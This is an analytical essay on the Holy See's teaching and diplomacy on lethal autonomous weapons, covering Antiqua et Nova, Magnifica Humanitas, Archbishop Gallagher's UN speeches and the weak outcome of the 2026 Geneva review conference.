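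Defenders of the note can reply that accepting blame is only part of answering for an act. The drafters point out that very deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached a result. If the weapon kills a farmer and nobody can find out why, the general can resign or go to prison, but he cannot give the farmer's family a reason. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) discusses a related idea from the philosophers Vallor and Vierkant, the "vulnerability gap," in which AI harms people and no one is properly placed to answer to them. The reply is weaker for a weapon whose engineers can explain every selection it makes.

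Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training and humanitarian worker who has written for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, makes an argument that also applies to that weapon. Somebody may authorise its use, but at the moment of death no one "holds that death in conscience and chooses it". The four steps show that a person must judge and must answer for the judgement. Owuamanam's argument adds that the judgement has to concern the particular human being who dies.

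With this addition, anyone who accepts Owuamanam's principle should also be uneasy about some old weapons, especially landmines, which nobody aims at a particular person. A gun crew that shells a position on a map often does not know whom it will kill. The crew does pick the place and the moment, but this makes it different only in degree from a general who releases an autonomous weapon over the same position for an hour.

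### Would machines obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and exhaustion. A machine has none of these feelings and no instinct to protect itself, so it could wait for better information before it fired. If it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a rule that kept humans in charge would lead to more civilian deaths.

The Holy See told the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2024 that lethal autonomous weapons systems "can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international humanitarian law" (quoted in footnote 186). In one sense this is right, because only someone who understands a law can choose to obey it. But a civilian is safe if the weapon doesn't hit her, whether or not it understands the law.

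Owuamanam accepts that people can argue about accuracy, but says that ending a human life "requires a conscience". This is the most consistent position open to a defender of the note, though it means accepting that human control might sometimes lead to more deaths. He goes too far when he doubts that morally serious people can disagree about it, since wanting fewer civilian deaths is a morally serious reason to disagree. He also draws a comparison with poison, which he says states banned because its users could not predict or contain whom it killed. This supports his case less than he thinks, because that reason would not apply to a more predictable weapon.

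Conscience can also make a soldier more merciful than the law requires. The law generally allows him to shoot a sleeping enemy conscript, but he may decide not to. In paragraph 94, on systems that score citizens by their past behaviour, *Antiqua et Nova* warns against letting algorithms exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness". The same concern applies to a weapon that follows the law perfectly but fires whenever the law and its orders allow. Its programmers could add a rule to spare sleeping soldiers, but they could not foresee every occasion for mercy.

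Paragraph 99 contains the reply most likely to persuade someone who cares only about the number of deaths. Antiqua et Nova argues there that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that war must be a last resort in self-defence, and that they could start a destabilising arms race. If machines halved the civilian deaths in each war but governments fought three times as many wars, total civilian deaths would rise by half. The document offers no evidence that wars would become that much more frequent. Still, the objection about frightened soldiers compares a machine with a soldier in a single battle and leaves out the decision to go to war.

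### War and the survival of humanity

Antiqua et Nova also covers the dangers of weapons that people control from a distance. Paragraph 99 quotes Francis's warning that remote-control systems have already made people less aware of the devastation these weapons cause and of their own responsibility for it. The argument that a machine may not make moral decisions does not rule out a drone whose pilot, thousands of miles from the target, makes the decision to kill, but the worry is that distance makes the pilot judge badly.

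In paragraph 101, Antiqua et Nova discusses "existential risk", reporting that some AI researchers fear the technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself. It says this "demands serious attention". It raises the risk in connection with weapons, calling it "a small step" from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of destruction on a large scale. Many researchers worry more about people losing control of very capable general-purpose systems, which need not be weapons. Antiqua et Nova mentions the loss of control in paragraph 45 but does not connect it to human survival.

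Among the dangers of AI, *Antiqua et Nova* treats misuse by people with malicious intentions as the "more immediate and pressing concern" (paragraph 102). This fits its view that AI is an extension of human power and that the history of human atrocities is the best guide to what may happen. But a less immediate danger can still need early action, and the document says little about what governments should do to keep control of more capable systems. It is firmer on weapons, calling for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" (paragraph 103).

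### What the note adds to the Rome Call

*Antiqua et Nova* mentions neither the Rome Call nor algorethics. The omission is odd because the document twice cites the address in which Francis defined algorethics, and it also refers to Martin Heidegger, Daniel Kahneman and a UNESCO guide to AI in education.

Antiqua et Nova still contains the substance of the Rome Call's six principles. Paragraph 46 calls for algorithms that are trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, to reduce bias. Footnote 94 quotes a 2023 speech in which Francis welcomed a growing consensus on "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". That list has equity in place of impartiality and omits only responsibility, which Antiqua et Nova discusses at length.

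Antiqua et Nova's main addition to the Rome Call is a limit that better design cannot remove. Paragraph 100 would rule out even a transparent, impartial and reliable autonomous weapon, because the objection concerns who makes the decision. The note also explains why responsibility has to be human, which the Rome Call assumes, and discusses problems that the Rome Call barely mentions, such as the concentration of power in a few companies (paragraph 53). It does not specify how much control a person must have over a weapon.

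### What Magnifica Humanitas keeps and changes

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV ruled out leaving a choice to kill to "opaque or automated processes" and insisted on "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", according to a passage quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). He also wanted responsibility defined at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it, as paragraph 44 of *Antiqua et Nova* had asked.

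Paragraph 100 concentrates on what the machine lacks, but Leo's sentence also sets a standard for the human. An officer might receive a list of forty targets from a program and have ten minutes to approve it. The program attacks nobody by itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon as the note describes one, and a person formally makes each decision. But he has fifteen seconds for each target and no idea how the program chose it, so it would be hard to call his control effective or self-aware. The encyclical's wording therefore applies to systems that paragraph 100 does not clearly cover.

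Leo also went further on the ethics of war. *Antiqua et Nova* raised the concern that autonomous weapons would undermine the principle of last resort. According to Owuamanam, Leo argued that handing decisions about the use of force to machines erodes the basis on which any war could be justified, and that the just-war tradition needs rethinking.

His best-known addition is the call to "disarm" AI. At the presentation of the encyclical on 25 May 2026, he said he had chosen the strong word deliberately. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared this to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, but added that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone, so he was not asking anyone to abolish AI.

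Owuamanam takes the word literally for weapons, as a demand to prohibit those that target people, and more broadly elsewhere, as a demand to free AI from armed competition and respect the variety of human cultures. Governments could write the literal demand into a treaty and check whether armies complied, but it is much harder to see how anyone would verify that AI had been freed from a logic of domination.

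Leo returned to the theme on 30 October 2026, shortly before states met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his statement that "machines are tools, not persons", which closely follows paragraph 59 of the note. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes his call for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force. That covers more decisions than the encyclical's sentence on lethal force, but "oversight" is weaker than "control", since a supervisor may be able to watch a system but not stop it. Leo probably did not mean to relax his demand, because in the same message he urged governments to move towards a ban.

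## What Gallagher and his diplomats ask of states: human control, a moratorium and a treaty

Gallagher had been asking governments for binding rules on autonomous weapons for three years when Pope Leo urged them in October 2026 to move towards a ban. He gave his two main speeches on AI at the UN in New York, one to the General Assembly and one to the Security Council.

### The speeches of 2023 and 2025

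AI took up only a few paragraphs of Gallagher's speech to the General Assembly on 26 September 2023, which also covered nuclear weapons, climate change and religious persecution. He asked states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems and to observe a moratorium until they had finished (Gallagher, *Statement by His Excellency Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher*, 2023). Other speakers at the session had also raised concerns about AI, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules for* (2023).

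He also supported an international organisation for AI that would help countries exchange scientific and technological information "for peaceful uses". The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly promotes civilian nuclear technology. It also inspects nuclear sites, but Gallagher did not propose inspections for AI.

He called for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". Msgr. John Putzer, then in charge of the Holy See's Geneva mission, had said almost the same thing at a CCW review conference in December 2021, with "supervision" in place of "oversight", according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021).

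Gallagher spoke to the Security Council on 25 September 2025, in a debate on AI that South Korea convened. In the text published by the Holy See (2025), he called for "an immediate moratorium on the development or use of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems) and a treaty to keep decisions over life and death under "meaningful human control". He did not repeat the proposal for an international organisation.

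His new concern was nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. He warned that bringing AI into them "introduces new unknown risks". A year later, Archbishop El-Kassis, the Holy See's observer in New York, argued that AI leaves people less time to decide and adds new sources of error and opacity, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat rues AI integration into nuclear weapons amid rising rhetoric*. For example, a warning system might mistake a satellite launch for a missile and give a president six minutes to respond. A rule against autonomous weapons would not remove this danger, because the president would still make the decision.

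### Why the Holy See wants all three

Human control requires a person who understands the situation to make an army's decisions about using force and to answer for them. A moratorium is a temporary halt, which governments can agree on without writing a full set of rules. A treaty creates a lasting legal duty for the states that join it.

A government that requires an officer to approve every strike may meet the standard of human control today, but a new defence minister could drop the requirement next year without breaking any promise to other countries. A treaty would forbid that. Because treaties take years to negotiate, the moratorium is meant to keep armies from buying thousands of autonomous weapons and coming to depend on them in the meantime.

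The Holy See's diplomats have described the sequence similarly. In 2024 the Holy See Mission to the UN backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026 and asked states to show restraint "in the meantime". The Holy See (2025) repeated the deadline on 22 May that year and described human control as a moral responsibility as well as a matter of legal accountability.

Gallagher did not define "meaningful" human control in either speech. A treaty would have to settle, for example, whether an officer who approves forty targets in ten minutes has enough control. On 24 October, the Holy See (2025) objected to landmines because anyone can set them off by accident, and extended "the same concern" to weapons without meaningful human control. The comparison suggests that somebody must exercise judgement close to the moment of the attack, and that a general's approval the week before would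 not be enough.

### A sentence about asylum seekers

In his 2023 speech, Gallagher took much of his case on AI from two addresses by Pope Francis that were connected with the Rome Call, though he did not name the Rome Call in the body of the speech. Francis gave one of them, *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis* (2023), to the Rome Call's signatories on 10 January 2023. He warned against uses of AI that discriminate against "the most fragile and excluded". He gave the example of asylum seekers and said it was "not acceptable that the decision about someone's life and future" should be left to an algorithm.

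Gallagher quoted the warning and the conclusion but replaced the words between them, including the reference to asylum seekers, with an ellipsis. He then told the General Assembly that the principle was valid in every situation, including that of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

The cut changes what the sentence seems to mean. Francis was talking about whether a country would let someone stay, but a delegate listening to Gallagher could easily have thought Francis meant killing. Extending his rule to weapons is still reasonable. Unlike a wrong asylum decision, which a court can sometimes correct, a death is permanent, so anyone who accepts the rule for asylum has even more reason to accept it for weapons.

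But Francis's example was about discrimination, and a weapon could select targets without bias. "Every situation" is also very broad, since a mortgage decision affects someone's future too. Gallagher made a better argument a few sentences later, when he said that only human beings can judge the ethical impact of their actions.

Gallagher's footnotes contain one clear mistake. Note 9 dates a quotation about how human and automatic inputs combine in "a personal act" to 28 February 2023, but it comes from the address Francis wrote for the signing of the Rome Call on 28 February 2020. Gallagher also reused the phrase "digital galaxy" from that address without quotation marks. Note 10, on the asylum sentence, has the right date. Note 11 correctly cites the January 2023 address for a passage on human rights, although Francis was quoting his 2020 address there. The wrong year does not misrepresent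 Francis, but the ellipsis in the asylum quotation hides what he was talking about.

### From the Rome Call to *Antiqua et Nova*

The Holy See's opposition to autonomous weapons predates the Rome Call by more than six years. In November 2013, it told a CCW meeting that the most critical problem was automated systems' inability "to make moral judgments over life and death" (Holy See, 2013).

The diplomats have used the Rome Call mainly in discussions of AI in general. On 6 May, at a UN meeting on AI and development, the Holy See (2025) described the pledge as a concrete example of different groups defining an ethical basis "essential for future regulatory frameworks". It said the principles could help lawmakers balance innovation and regulation. The pledge is voluntary, but legislators can borrow its principles and add the definitions and penalties it lacks.

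Less than five months later, Gallagher addressed the Security Council without mentioning the Rome Call. He cited *Antiqua et Nova* twice, including paragraph 100 for the claim that autonomous weapons lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment". The most likely reason is the difference in subject, since the Rome Call does not mention weapons.

The words Gallagher cited had come from his own diplomats. The Holy See's ambassador in Geneva used them in 2021, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*. Francis repeated them in his message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, and the doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova* quoted Francis. By 2025 Gallagher could therefore cite the note for them. This gave the same argument more authority for Catholics, but gave governments that reject the Church's teaching no new reason to accept it.

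### What the diplomats added in 2026

Msgr. Pacho, Gallagher's undersecretary, told the Conference on Disarmament in February that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, "the burden of responsibility" disappears and conflict becomes easier to start. He asked for an immediate moratorium. Crux (2026) contrasted his appeal with a January memo in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sought to incorporate AI and autonomy more fully into military planning and tactics.

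The Holy See also took part in two new UN efforts on AI in general. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the technology's risks and effects. On 19 June the Holy See (2026) welcomed its work and argued that ethics must inform technical work "from the outset". This is the central idea of algorethics, but the delegation cited *Magnifica Humanitas* for it and did not mention the Rome Call.

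The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss rules for AI. Archbishop Balestrero told its meeting on 7 July that robust governance did not mean "placing limits on AI as obstacles for their own sake", Catholic Culture reports. He wanted humans to oversee every critical choice an automated system makes. This would presumably cover weapons and hospital programs that decide which patients to treat first.

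The Holy See made its most detailed request in a working paper for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that one of the paper's four parts is titled "The imperative of effective and self-aware human agency", which echoes the encyclical's standard for human control. In the paper, the Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium on all LAWS and asked for a specific prohibition on any that attack people or that "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties".

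This gives negotiators a more precise standard than "meaningful human control". A system that shoots down incoming rockets does not target people, so the specific prohibition would not cover it unless its users expected accidental casualties, for instance from falling debris. A drone that hunts individual soldiers would clearly be illegal. The wording that Catholic Culture quotes does not settle whether a drone that attacks tanks would be, since it targets a vehicle but also kills the crew, whose deaths are not accidental.

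The second half of the prohibition goes well beyond existing law. The laws of war allow an attack that is expected to kill some civilians, as long as their deaths would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's wording would ban an autonomous weapon if it were expected to cause accidental casualties.

### Objections to a ban

Some opponents argue that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law already forbids armies from deliberately attacking civilians or using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters. A commander who released an indiscriminate drone over a town would break that law regardless of how the drone worked.

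The usual reply, as in the Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, is that a machine cannot be morally responsible for obeying that law. An autonomous weapon, unlike a rifle, selects its target, a choice that a person is expected to make under the law. A lawyer could answer that the law binds commanders rather than weapons, but existing treaties are unclear on whether a commander may leave that choice to a machine.

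Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, an earlier observer in Geneva, made a more legal argument. He asked how autonomous weapons could respond to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", OC Catholic reports. The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 under which those principles protect people in cases that no treaty covers. In August 2024 the Holy See cited conferences on autonomous weapons, including one in Vienna that April, as signs of a growing public conscience. Conferences attended by diplomats and specialists are weak evidence of that. The clause is also part of existing law, so relying on it partly concedes the opponents' point that existing law is enough. It is best used to show that the law is unsettled, which is a good reason to write a treaty.

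A second objection is that rivals will not stop. An army that observed a moratorium alone would give up drones that could finish an attack without a pilot when the enemy jammed their radio links. Gallagher is asking states to agree to halt together, but the agreement has to include the countries with the most advanced weapons.

Jurkovič answered this objection in November 2018 by urging states to act before an arms race began. Catholic Online's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) quotes him as saying "Now is the time" to keep LAWS from becoming "the reality of tomorrow's warfare". That opportunity has largely passed. Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

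The November working paper gives a more useful reply, warning that unforeseen interactions between opposing sides' algorithms could cause "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". Two patrol systems might each treat the other's defensive move as an attack and exchange fire before an officer on either side understood what had happened. Because this danger exists only when both sides have such systems, a country that deploys them to keep up with its rival helps to create it. Even hostile governments therefore share an interest in limits. But cheating is hard to detect when a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous, and Gallagher offered no method of verification in either speech.

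Craig Albert, a Catholic who teaches security studies at Augusta University, argues that militaries can use AI responsibly. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (2026), he says democracies must be ready to use AI in war to protect human dignity. He wants them to keep developing it with "much better, stronger guardrails".

Albert and the Holy See may disagree less than they appear to. A moratorium on LAWS would not cover programs that plan supply routes or translate intercepted messages. If Albert's guardrails required a person to make every decision to kill, they would meet Gallagher's main demand. Guardrails that only made an autonomous weapon more accurate would not meet it, because *Magnifica Humanitas*, in a passage that Albert quotes, forbids entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The two sides also disagree about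 the just-war doctrine, which Albert defends and Leo called outdated.

### What the Geneva conference decided

Many wanted a stronger result from the review conference. In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line", Silverman reports. By midweek in Geneva, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

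But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The Holy See is also a party, but its veto does little to help it get rules adopted. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia opposed formal negotiations throughout the week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

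The text grew weaker as the conference went on. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority supported early in the week. By Thursday evening, negotiators were considering wording under which the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. At about two on Saturday morning, a draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

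The conference's final decision, on 21 November, was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The decision does not require the instrument to be legally binding. Government experts will report back in 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward", according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

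States now have a mandate to draft something, as Switzerland says, but they have not met Gallagher's requests. The 2026 deadline that his diplomats supported will pass without a treaty, and governments have not agreed to stop developing or using the weapons during the talks. The delay strengthens the case for a moratorium, since armies will have at least two more years to deploy these systems. It also makes a moratorium harder to obtain, because a halt lasting until negotiations end could now last indefinitely.

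Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty Lex International Fund, concludes that states serious about regulation will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the Holy See could vote at a conference open to all states. Russia and the United States would probably stay away, but the Holy See has accepted such absences before. It strongly supports the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined.
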